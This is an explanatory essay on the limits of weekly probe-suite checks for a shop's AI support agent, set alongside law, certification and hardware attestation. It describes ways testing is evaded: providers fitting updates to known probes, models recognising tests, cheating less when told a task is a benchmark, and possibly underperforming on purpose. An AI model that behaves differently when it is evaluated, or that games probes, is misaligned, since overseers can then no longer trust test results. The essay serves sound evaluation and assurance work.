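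In July, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compared four leading models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's attacks did not succeed against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a real difference in protection, although the result covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried.

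So resistance can carry over to new attacks to some extent. Testers who adapt have to devise attacks that suit the system they are testing, and if skilled people need seven hours to succeed, a casual fraudster will probably give up. The shop could usefully commission such a test before approving its agent. That test would provide the evidence about new attacks, and a pass in the weekly comparison would add only that the agent has probably not changed much since the test.

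The measured effort can also go out of date while the agent stays the same. Testers might need six hours to break the agent in January, and someone might publish a program in February that does it in ten minutes. The agent's answers to the 500 probes would still match its earlier ones.

### Baselines in intrusion detection

Computer security has used baselines to catch unknown attacks for almost forty years, which may seem to contradict the argument. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) set out the approach. She hypothesised that someone who exploits a weakness will use the system abnormally. A program can therefore look for attacks without knowing what the weakness is. It builds a profile of each user's normal activity, such as when they log in and which files they read, and checks the system's activity records for departures from it.

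Denning's method and a probe suite both compare new behaviour with a baseline. Denning's method uses activity records, which include whatever the attacker does, but the shop's probe results include only the agent's answers to questions the shop wrote. The fraudster's email is therefore never part of the comparison.

A detector that monitored the agent's real work could detect June's fraud. If the shop normally pays 40 refunds a week and then pays 340, the increase alone is suspicious, even if nobody has seen the new wording. The first premise of the argument doesn't hold for such a detector, because its alarms depend on what customers send. That week's probe run repeats January's questions, and the agent answers them as it did in January.

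Such detectors also miss some attacks. When Li and colleagues tested their live monitoring of agents on supercomputers, it detected 75% of attacks using the declared limits alone and needed patterns from known attacks to reach 100%.

### What a detector with a fixed window misses

In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) worked out exactly which anomalies one of these detectors, stide, misses. Stide monitors *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. During normal operation, it slides a window of fixed length along the list of calls and stores every sequence that appears in the window. Later it reports any sequence of that length that it has not stored. Earlier researchers had found by trial and error that the window had to cover at least six calls to detect every attack in their data, but they had not explained why.

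Tan and Maxion define a *minimal foreign sequence* as one that never occurs in the normal record, although all its shorter parts do. Suppose the normal record contains A followed by B, and elsewhere B followed by C, but never A, B, C in a row. If an attack produces A, B, C, a window of two calls shows only AB and BC, which are both familiar. The window must cover at least three calls to show the unfamiliar sequence.

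Tan and Maxion tested this on artificial data. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of 2 to 9 elements and ran stide with windows of 2 to 15, which made 112 combinations. Stide detected the sequence in the 84 combinations where the window was at least as long as the sequence, and missed it in the other 28.

They then examined the real attack data. Ten of the 11 records they listed contained a minimal foreign sequence of two calls. The other record contained only one such sequence, which was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. The window had to cover six calls because of that single record, so different data would have led to a different number.

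Two of Tan and Maxion's findings also apply to probe suites. Stide can combine nearby mismatches to make a signal clearer, but when the window is too short, there are no mismatches to combine. Similarly, a better statistical test cannot recover behaviour that no probe elicited. Tan and Maxion also point out that normal data may not be enough to choose the right window, because foreign sequences occur only in the data under test. The shop likewise cannot tell from January's baseline which probe it will need in June.

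But stide's blind spot is easier to fix than the probe suite's. Tan and Maxion ran a second detector that calculated how probable each call was given the calls just before it. On the same data, it detected the inserted sequences even with windows shorter than the sequences, because their parts were rare in the normal data. Stide had missed information that was in the data. When someone discovers a new attack on the unchanged support agent, the answers to the old probes contain no information about it, so a different comparison method would not help.

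Tan and Maxion did not know whether the six-call sequence in the real data came from the attack or merely from too short a record of normal activity. They also reported early signs that an attacker could disguise an attack so that it contained only familiar sequences. This would be easy for the shop's fraudster, because a false refund may involve the same order look-up, payment and polite reply as a genuine one. A detector might flag nothing until the number of refunds became unusual. Tests of live monitors can mislead in the same way as tests of defences. In November 2026, AISI warned that the choice of attack strategy can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

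### Two uses of attack probes

Known attacks are still worth including in the suite because they can show that the agent's resistance has weakened. For example, an update might relax the model's safety training, or someone might switch off a filter. Promptfoo describes a check for this in which a team runs a set of attacks, records the share that succeed, and later repeats the same attacks.

Suppose 100 of the shop's 500 probes are attacks, of which two worked at approval and 12 work now. If the agent's resistance had not changed, an increase this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the team has good reason to investigate. Old attacks are useful for detecting such changes because they stay the same. Promptfoo warns that newly generated attacks introduce variation that can hide drift or look like it.

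The alarm has to depend on the change since approval, but Promptfoo's sample script raises one when more than 15% of attacks succeed. Under that rule, successful attacks on the shop's agent could rise from 2 to 15 without an alarm, even though the agent's resistance had clearly weakened.

A steady or falling success rate does not show that the agent is secure. All 100 attacks were already known in January, and the provider may have trained its model on many of them since. Promptfoo's guide would class a fall from two successes to zero as a security improvement. It may be one, but the results from *The Attacker Moves Second* suggest that training on known attacks can lower the number of successes without making new attacks any harder.

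Promptfoo also recommends generating new attacks every week or month, separately from repeating the old ones. The shop can likewise add June's fraudulent email to its suite once somebody has discovered it. The shop then has to record a refusal as the baseline, rather than the agent's current answer.

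## Systems that behave differently when they are probed

Adding June's fraudulent email to the suite helps only if the agent treats the team's copy as it would treat the same email from a customer. Every probe depends on the same assumption, and comparing the answers with the baseline cannot test it, because both sets of answers come from probes.

The assumption can fail simply because the system is probed under different settings from those used in normal operation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. One set of questions tested whether the models would turn down chances to expand their own resources or access. When the models reasoned before answering, the harmfully trained one turned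 down these chances 1.2 percentage points less often, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. If the shop probed its agent with reasoning on but served customers with it off to save money, the check could miss a change of that size. The shop can avoid this by using the same settings for both.

### A provider that knows the probes

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a threat they call a *concealed update*. A provider changes its system and deliberately tunes the new version to answer the expected probes as the old one did. It may be able to predict the probes from public benchmarks, standard auditing practice or its own logs of users' requests. The shop makes this easy by sending the same 500 messages through the provider's servers every week.

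If the provider has identified the probes and fitted its system to them, no method based on those probes will work. The check then loses its main strength, which is detecting a swapped model. After a concealed update, customers could get different answers to nearly every email while the 500 recorded answers stayed the same. More repetitions would not help. Ristea and Mavroudis assume that the verifier can send as many queries as it likes, and still conclude that comparing answers can detect unintended changes but does not prove a system's identity against a motivated provider.

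A large provider has little reason to go to this trouble for one shop's suite, but more reason to do so for a regulator's suite or a public one that many customers use. Fitting can also happen without intent to deceive, for example if published probes and their expected answers end up in a model's training data.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

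The official test was much like a fixed probe suite. Every car went through the same published sequence of speeds in a laboratory, which made the results comparable but the test predictable. Repeating the test every year would not have exposed the software, because it was already there when regulators approved the car, and each new result would have matched the original.

The discrepancy emerged after researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. They compared the test with real use, whereas a baseline check compares one test with another. The shop could make a similar comparison, since it has a record of how its agent treated real customers.

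### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test even if nobody programmed it to. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate. Researchers can count how often a model says it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer.

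In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged its evaluators or refused to answer in about 13% of cases, much more often than earlier Claude models.

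More recent models more often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a single model that November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

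The company's technical report on the model also has a figure based on internal readings, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

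These percentages come from different tests and definitions, so they do not form a single trend. They also depend heavily on the kind of task. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examined 15 models on tasks containing hints about which answer someone preferred. For 11 of the models, the written reasoning treated the task as a test less than 5% of the time under every condition.

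Counting such remarks can also miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and for every model the classifier distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

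### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still answer as it otherwise would. In one of Kaplan's experiments, the model read 100 exchanges of harmful medical advice before each probe. The model mentioned a test in its reasoning on 75% of probes, compared with 11% to 15% without the exchanges, but its answers to the questions about resources and access did not shift detectably. The probes that looked most like tests also showed no more drift than the others, though Kaplan does not rule out an effect.

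To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to give the model the same task twice and vary only whether it believes the task is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating, adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The added sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

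The contrast is striking, but peralice calls the work "very tentative". The project took a couple of days, and the comparison used one task and a sentence chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. Being told that it is in a test may also affect a model differently than figuring that out itself.

Another approach leaves the task unchanged and suppresses the model's internal representation of a test. When Anthropic did this to Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, although Transformer notes that the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. For a later model, *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse.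 If so, the model would show the same caution in real use, and the test results would be less misleading than they seem.

For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a judge's opinion that awareness influenced a choice does not establish what the model would have done without it.

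Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, also reports Anthropic's warning that models could deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities. The shop's agent might be stricter than usual with a refund claim it recognises as a test, or it might approve the refund because it thinks no real money is involved.

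The shop can check this without seeing inside the model. It could take 200 doubtful claims from real customers, restore the order records to their state at the time, and send the same emails again from its test account. Suppose the agent paid 30 of the claims when customers sent them and 12 when they came from the test account. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If the agent had not changed in the meantime, the shop would have good evidence that the agent treats the test account differently.

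### Why a constant difference produces no drift

Suppose the agent pays 10% of forged receipts when it takes them for real claims, but only 2% when it suspects a test. If it recognises every probe, the baseline and every later check show a rate of 2%, so the agent passes. Customers with forged receipts have been succeeding at five times the measured rate since the agent was approved.

Now suppose that recognition itself changes. At approval, the agent recognises 2% of the probes with forged receipts, so it pays on 9.8% of them. An update then raises recognition to 20.6%, the same rise as in the OpenAI training run, and also makes the agent more careless, so that it pays 12% of the forged receipts it takes for real. The rate on the probes becomes

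0.206 × 2% + 0.794 × 12% = 9.9%

The two changes almost cancel out. Customers now succeed 12% of the time instead of 10%, but the rate on the probes has barely moved.

The opposite error is also possible. If recognition rose to 100% and nothing else changed, the rate on the probes would fall from 9.8% to 2%. The team might record a large improvement in security even though nothing had changed for customers.

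### Agents that remember the probes

Probing can change an agent that keeps notes between conversations. After several months, the support agent's notes might record that one account sends strange refund claims every Monday. If the agent then became stricter with that account, the check would report drift that no customer had experienced. The agent could also generalise from the probes, for example by concluding that late claims are usually fraudulent, and start refusing honest customers.

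Weekly probing could change the behaviour of an agent with lasting memory. This follows from how such agents work, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest experiment, Kaplan's, placed earlier exchanges in the same conversation instead of using a lasting memory. Even when the 100 earlier exchanges contained only correct advice, the model mentioned a test on 39% of probes. After 100 harmful exchanges, it reached its text limit before answering on 55 of 790 probes. Earlier exchanges can therefore affect how a model handles a probe, but the experiment does not show that weekly probing alters a deployed agent.

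Probing a fresh copy avoids the problem but leaves out the live agent's memory. If the software allows it, the shop can instead copy the live agent with its memory, probe the copy and then delete it.

### Secret, random and disguised probes

A provider cannot fit its system to probes it has not identified. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend splitting the suite into public probes, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and private probes, which stay secret and change over time. If answers to the public probes stay the same but answers to the private ones shift, the provider may have adapted its system to the public set.

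For example, the shop could publish 250 probes and keep 250 private. About 24 answers in each half would differ between runs of an unchanged agent, at the rate of variation used earlier. If 24 public answers but 70 private ones differed, the team would have good reason to suspect that someone had fitted the system to the public half.

Private probes are hard to keep secret because each one passes through the provider's servers, starting when the shop records the baseline answer. The provider may have kept that message without knowing it was a probe, but receiving it again would be a clue. With an openly released model, the shop could record the baseline on its own copy, so the provider would first see each probe on the day of the check.

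Drawing a secret random subset of the probes, as ProbeID does for tools, makes it harder for a provider to pass by fitting its system to only some of them. Suppose a provider has fitted its system to 450 of the 500 probes. A random draw of 50 would include about five that it hadn't fitted, and the chance of drawing none is less than 1%. But about five answers in 50 would differ anyway, so five more might not stand out. If the provider had fitted its system to all 500, the random draw would make no difference.

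Probes that resemble ordinary traffic are harder for both the provider and the model to recognise. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend varying the accounts, locations and usage patterns behind the probes so that the provider is less likely to identify them. The content must also convince the model. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a short news summary, advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. The shop's test orders should therefore have plausible products, dates and delivery records. Even then, the team cannot be sure that the agent takes the probes for real mail. Kumari reports that Anthropic is working on more realistic tests but considers its own measures of evaluation awareness imperfect.

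These precautions make the answers better evidence of how the agent treats customers who send the same kinds of email, but they do not extend the check to other kinds. A secret probe about a late refund still tests only late refunds, and a random subset of the 500 cannot test anything that the full suite leaves out. The check would still miss the invoice rule, even if the agent treated every probe as it treats real mail.

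## What a passed attestation entitles anyone to believe

Suppose the support agent treats probes like real mail and passes Monday's check. That pass is strong evidence against a swapped model, very weak evidence against the invoice rule, and no evidence against a weakness the agent has had since approval.

### From a pass to a probability

Bayes' rule puts numbers on these differences. It combines the probability of a fault before the check (the *prior*) with the chances of a pass with and without the fault:

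P(fault | pass) = P(fault) × P(pass | fault) / [P(fault) × P(pass | fault) + P(no fault) × P(pass | no fault)]

We assume a prior of 10% for each fault separately. The figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured how common such faults are. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an agent without the fault passes 95% of the time.

Assume the suite detects a broad change, such as a new model, 95% of the time. An agent with the change then passes 5% of the time, and the probability of the change after a pass is

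0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.860 = 0.6%

For the invoice rule, the chance that at least one of 500 random probes contains the dangerous format is 4.9%, as calculated earlier. Assume generously that any such probe sets off the alarm. An agent with the rule then passes if no probe has the format (95.1%) and there is no false alarm (95%), which happens 90.4% of the time:

0.10 × 0.904 / (0.10 × 0.904 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.0904 / 0.9454 = 9.6%

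An agent with an undiscovered weakness has not changed since approval, so it passes 95% of the time, exactly like an agent without the weakness:

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.095 / 0.950 = 10%

The same results are easier to picture with 10,000 shops that have one agent each. Each fault is present in 1,000 of those agents.

| Fault | Agents with the fault that pass | Agents without it that pass | Chance of the fault after a pass |
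|---|---|---|---|
| Broad change | 50 of 1,000 | 8,550 of 9,000 | 0.6% |
| Hidden invoice rule | 904 of 1,000 | 8,550 of 9,000 | 9.6% |
| Weakness present since approval | 950 of 1,000 | 8,550 of 9,000 | 10% |

If the three faults are independent, the chance that the agent has at least one of them was 27% before the check and is 19% after it. Nearly all of the drop comes from ruling out the broad change.

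These percentages depend on the prior, but a pass divides the odds of a broad change by 19 whatever the prior, because an agent without the change is 19 times as likely to pass as one with it. If the shop had put the probability of a swap at 50%, perhaps because the provider had just announced cost cuts, a pass would lower it to 5%.

How much a pass lowers the probability of a model swap depends on the suite's detection power, which the team can measure. Gao and colleagues' test had about 75% power for swaps within the Llama family. At that power, a pass would lower the probability of a swap from 10% to 2.8%. At 20% power, it would lower it only to 8.6%. A team that has not measured its suite's power therefore does not know how far a pass should lower its estimate.

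### A year of passes

Repeated passes are useful evidence against a lasting broad change. If the weekly results were independent, a second pass would reduce the probability of such a change from 0.6% to about 0.03%. The real figure is probably higher, since every check uses the same probes and baseline.

After 52 passes, the probability that the invoice rule is present is still 9.6%, the same as after the first, because repeating the same probes adds no new evidence about it. If the shop had used 500 fresh random probes each week, a rule in place all year would have had only a 7.4% chance of going undetected, and 52 passes would have lowered the probability to 0.8%.

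For the undiscovered weakness, the probability stays at 10% however many checks the agent passes.

### No failures in 500 random probes

The shop may also want to know how often the agent makes mistakes of any kind. Suppose the team picks 500 real emails at random, and someone who knows the returns policy finds all 500 of the agent's answers correct. The true failure rate could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be large.

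If the agent fails on a share p of such emails, the chance of no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.6%

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to 3/n for any large n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 95% refers to the reliability of the method, meaning that if the true rate were above 0.6%, a random sample of 500 would contain no failures less than 5% of the time.

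A rate of 0.6% would mean 12 mistakes a day for a shop that receives 2,000 emails daily, so even a perfect score leaves room for many errors. A single failure among the 500 would raise the upper bound to about 0.9%.

A weekly check can easily break the rule's conditions. The rule needs probes drawn at random from the mail the shop wants to know about, so it gives no bound for a handwritten suite. Repeating the same 500 emails does not increase n. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is right. If the team only compares answers with the baseline, a clean result bounds the share of emails on which the agent's answer has changed, but not the share on which it is wrong.

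### Emails that an attacker chooses

The 0.6% bound applies to the average failure rate over ordinary mail, so it does not limit how often the agent fails on a fraudster's mail. With the invoice rule in place, an otherwise faultless agent fails on one random email in 10,000, well within the bound, but it fails on every email from someone who knows the format and always uses it.

An attacker doesn't need to know the weakness in advance. Suppose one wording in a thousand gets an improper refund. Someone who tries 1,000 independent wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. An attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly, so the failure rate on their later emails may be close to 100%, even though the rate on a random wording is still 0.1%.

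The failure rate of one defence that Nasr and colleagues tested rose from 2% to 96% once attackers adapted to it. A clean sample of ordinary emails therefore gives no useful upper limit on an attacker's success rate. A limit would have to come from something that restricts the attacker, such as a cap on refunds that the agent cannot override.

### What a pass carries forward from the approval

Ristea and Mavroudis divide a safety claim into two parts. The *substantive* claim is that someone evaluated a configuration and found it safe, and the *referential* claim is that the system now in use is that configuration. They call a safety claim *bound* if later users can reliably tell which configuration it refers to, and *unbound* if they cannot. An unbound claim may be true of the system the evaluators saw, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the system now in use.

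Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded a correction. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed as the remedy. Even a thorough investigation of one version would leave regulators unsure what the findings meant for the other.

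A passed behavioural attestation can support the referential claim by lowering the probability that a change has occurred, but it cannot settle the claim as a file's hash can. Ristea and Mavroudis say that confidence grows with the number of probes, but this is true only for changes the added probes can reveal.

A pass adds no support to the original evaluation's conclusion. Suppose the January evaluation made the shop 90% confident that its agent had no serious weakness in handling refunds. Even if a later check could prove that nothing had changed, the shop would still be only 90% confident. If there is a 0.6% chance of a broad change, and no other changes to consider, the probability that the agent had no serious weakness in January and has not changed since is 0.90 × 0.994, or about 89.5%.

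Carrying the approval forward therefore also carries forward any weakness the evaluators missed in January. If similar agents elsewhere turn out to have such a weakness, the shop should become less confident in its own agent, even if that agent hasn't changed.

### How quickly a pass goes out of date

A pass describes the agent at the time of the check. With weekly checks, a change made at a random moment goes undetected for an average of 3.5 days, even if the next check is certain to detect it.

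When detection is not certain, each miss adds a week. If the check has power d every week, and the weekly results are independent, the average number of misses is 1/d − 1. The average delay in days is then

3.5 + 7 × (1/d − 1)

The expected delay before an alarm is 3.9 days at 95% power, 5.8 days at 75% and 31.5 days at 20%, not counting the time needed to investigate the alarm. The formula for this delay does not apply to the invoice rule, because a fixed suite that misses it once will keep missing it.

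Some changes are made and reversed between checks. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users lasted about four days, so a weekly check at a random time would have had roughly a 57% chance of running while the update was in use.

New changes can soon become a bigger worry than old ones that the check missed. Chauvin and colleagues found 2.2 likely changes a year for Fireworks. At that rate, the chance of at least one change in the week after a pass is about 4%. On Monday, the shop's main doubt about a broad change is the 0.6% chance that the check missed one, but by Sunday the 4% chance of a new change matters more.

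An agent with a lasting memory can change without any update from the provider. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that such an agent is not the same test object from one week to the next, so evidence about it can go out of date even if nobody has declared a change. They recommend that the people responsible set conditions under which the evidence expires and name someone to deal with the remaining uncertainty.

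### A statement that the evidence supports

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices for military systems. They say a justified conclusion has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why evidence from test conditions supports the claim about real use. For AI agents, they consider the argument the weakest of the three. Existing methods do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but if they mature, they can support narrower claims, such as those about a defined range of tasks.

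The shop could easily publish a claim that is too broad:

> Our AI support agent is safe and secure. Weekly tests across 500 scenarios confirm that it remains fully protected against fraud.

The weekly check does not support the claim "safe and secure". Any support for that would have to come from the original evaluation. The check does not support "fully protected against fraud" either, because that claim depends on attackers' emails, which the check does not sample. A reader can't tell from the number 500 which changes the tests would catch, however thorough it sounds.

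A statement that the evidence supports is longer and less impressive:

> On Monday 15 June 2026, the security team sent the 500 probes in suite 1 to the support agent from a test account, using the same settings as for customers. Beyond normal variation, the answers differed from those recorded on 12–16 January 2026 by less than the tolerance of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent made no refund payments that were absent from the January record. When nothing has changed, the check raises an alarm 5% of the time. In trials with a substitute model, it detected the swap 95% of the time. The team has not measured how often it detects smaller changes. This result is evidence that the agent has not changed broadly since January. It does not cover kinds of email that are missing from the suite, behaviour that depends on a rare feature of an email, weaknesses the agent already had in January,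 attacks discovered since then, or differences in how the agent treats the test account and customers. This statement expires on 22 June, or earlier if the shop or the provider changes the agent.

Each detail lets a reader draw a conclusion or rule one out. Readers need the detection power to do the Bayes calculation. Without the tolerance, they might take "no change detected" to mean that the answers were identical. From the exclusions, the finance department can see that it still needs another way to notice fraud.

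Some published assessments are nearly this detailed. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes a November 2026 review of a product that controls what AI agents are allowed to do. According to the company, the security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 specific claims about version 26.2, found none unmet and recorded one area of doubt, about accessibility. A buyer can tell which product and claims the assessors looked at. This is easier for a numbered software release than for the shop's agent, whose provider can change the model without changing its name.

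### What the law requires after approval

Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, the European Union's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the 2026 amendments that set these dates left the core requirements unchanged. Systems already in service by these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

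The shop's support agent would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, since the Act's listed uses don't include answering customers or paying refunds. A tool that screened the shop's job applicants would count. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, uses a retailer's screening tool to explain the rule on substantial modifications. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the purpose the assessors considered.

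Some cases remain difficult. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model and the tool's accuracy shifts significantly, whether the tool needs reassessment depends partly on whether the original assessment allowed for such updates. A provider can therefore reduce later reassessments by defining the original one broadly. The retailer might also lower the score applicants need for the shortlist, which changes who gets through although the code and training data stay the same.

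CERRE also describes a hospital where one AI system calculates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alert afterwards. An update to the first system can make the second less reliable, even if the second hasn't changed. A fixed suite that fed the alert system the old risk scores would find no change, so the hospital would have to probe the two systems together.

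Behavioural attestation could help a provider or regulator notice a modification, but it would not settle whether the modification was substantial. CERRE suggests that official guidance could include numerical performance thresholds where feasible. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

Under Recital 128 of the EU AI Act, only a change to the system or its purpose can trigger reassessment, so a new attack on an unchanged system does not. A separate duty to monitor systems after they reach the market covers problems that emerge in use. Article 43 doesn't require the assessment to state what its tests could have missed, although Article 13 requires providers to tell the organisations using a system about its known limitations.

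The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes a different approach. It requires developers of the most heavily trained AI models to publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also explain how they decide that a modification is substantial, so they largely set the threshold themselves.

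From 2028, those large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The audit takes place even if the model hasn't changed, which avoids one weakness of rules triggered only by a modification. But the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own published safety framework. The law does not require the auditor to certify that the model is safe.

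The audit report must describe its methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, but the section on audits does not require it to state its methods' detection power or list the faults they could miss. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Catastrophic risk here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so the ban would not apply to the shop's claim about fraud.

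### Private certificates for agents

A shop that wants independent evidence about its support agent is more likely to come across a private certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched one of the main schemes, AIUC-1, in 2025. Bramwell (October 2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the company had joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents.

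AIUC-1 covers individual agents, not just a company's general policies. Sensiba (2026), a firm that conducts AIUC-1 audits, explains that an independent auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs technical tests, including thousands of adversarial prompts. Together, these give much broader evidence than the shop's weekly comparison, because an auditor who reads the configuration might find a badly written payment rule that no prompt would trigger.

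Testing continues after approval. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, an entry for a certified product, lists quarterly *red teaming* as part of the scheme, in which testers attack the system to look for weaknesses. New attacks could reveal a weakness that a fixed suite would miss. But because rounds are three months apart, even a change that testers were certain to detect in the next round would go undetected for about a month and a half on average.

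Using "thousands of adversarial prompts" does not show how well the tests work. If an agent resisted all of 3,000 prompts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate for prompts drawn in the same way, but no bound for an attacker who adapts. Sensiba's announcement does not report what share of known faults the prompts detect.

Marketing can also claim more than such tests support. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from BSI, the British standards body that carries out part of the audit, says that certification helps organisations demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". "Enough" leaves room for judgment, but a buyer would still need to know which deployment, version and attacks the testers had in mind.

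BSI is more precise about the legal limits of its other services. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI's AI risk-management certificate does not replace a conformity assessment required by law. A buyer can learn from this what the certificate can be used for, but not which faults an assessed product might still have. Before relying on any of these certificates, the shop should ask for the tested configuration, the date, and the results of tests on agents with planted faults.

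## Measures that cover what the probes miss

Other measures cover some of the cases the weekly check misses, but each needs something the check doesn't, such as the provider's cooperation, skilled testers, or people to investigate alerts.

### Proof of which software is running

Cryptographic attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that runs a program in isolation, even from the computer's owner. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the platform. The customer then compares the signed hash with a reference value. Any change to the program produces a different hash.

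A language model needs an extra step, because its weights are a file that the server software loads after starting. In Imamura's sketch, the server software is public, so the customer can check what it does. The server computes the hash of the weights and adds it to the signed report. The customer can trust this hash because the same report proves which server software computed it.

Such a report would reveal a swapped model even if its answers were very similar to those of the approved one. It would also reveal the invoice rule as soon as an update added it, provided the rule was in something the report measures. The rarity of the invoice format does not matter, because the hash depends on the files and not on any email. The report would likewise reveal a signature backdoor planted after approval, which no practical number of probes could find, and an update that a provider has tuned to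 pass the expected probes.

The protection covers only what the hardware measures. If the provider attests only the weights, it could add the invoice rule as a filter in front of the model without changing the hash. Similarly, Imamura notes that a shared library loaded while a program is running can change without changing the program's own hash. An agent's memory is even harder to attest because it changes with every conversation and has no fixed value to match. The shop also needs proof that its customers' emails reach the attested machine.

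A hash can't show whether a change matters. Ristea and Mavroudis logged 37 configuration codes for the steadiest OpenAI model name. If only half of those reflected changes to measured software, the shop would have had about 18 new hashes to accept or reject in about two months. The 500 probes would help it decide, because they can show whether the agent's answers changed along with the hash. Ristea and Mavroudis also treat attestation and outside testing as complementary.

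The main drawback is that the provider has to take part and run its service on suitable hardware. Isolation also slows the computation, though Imamura expects the slowdown to be a constant factor regardless of the computation's complexity. The customer also has to trust the chip maker. Imamura cites an attack in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from current platforms, which would let an attacker forge reports. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the provider has.

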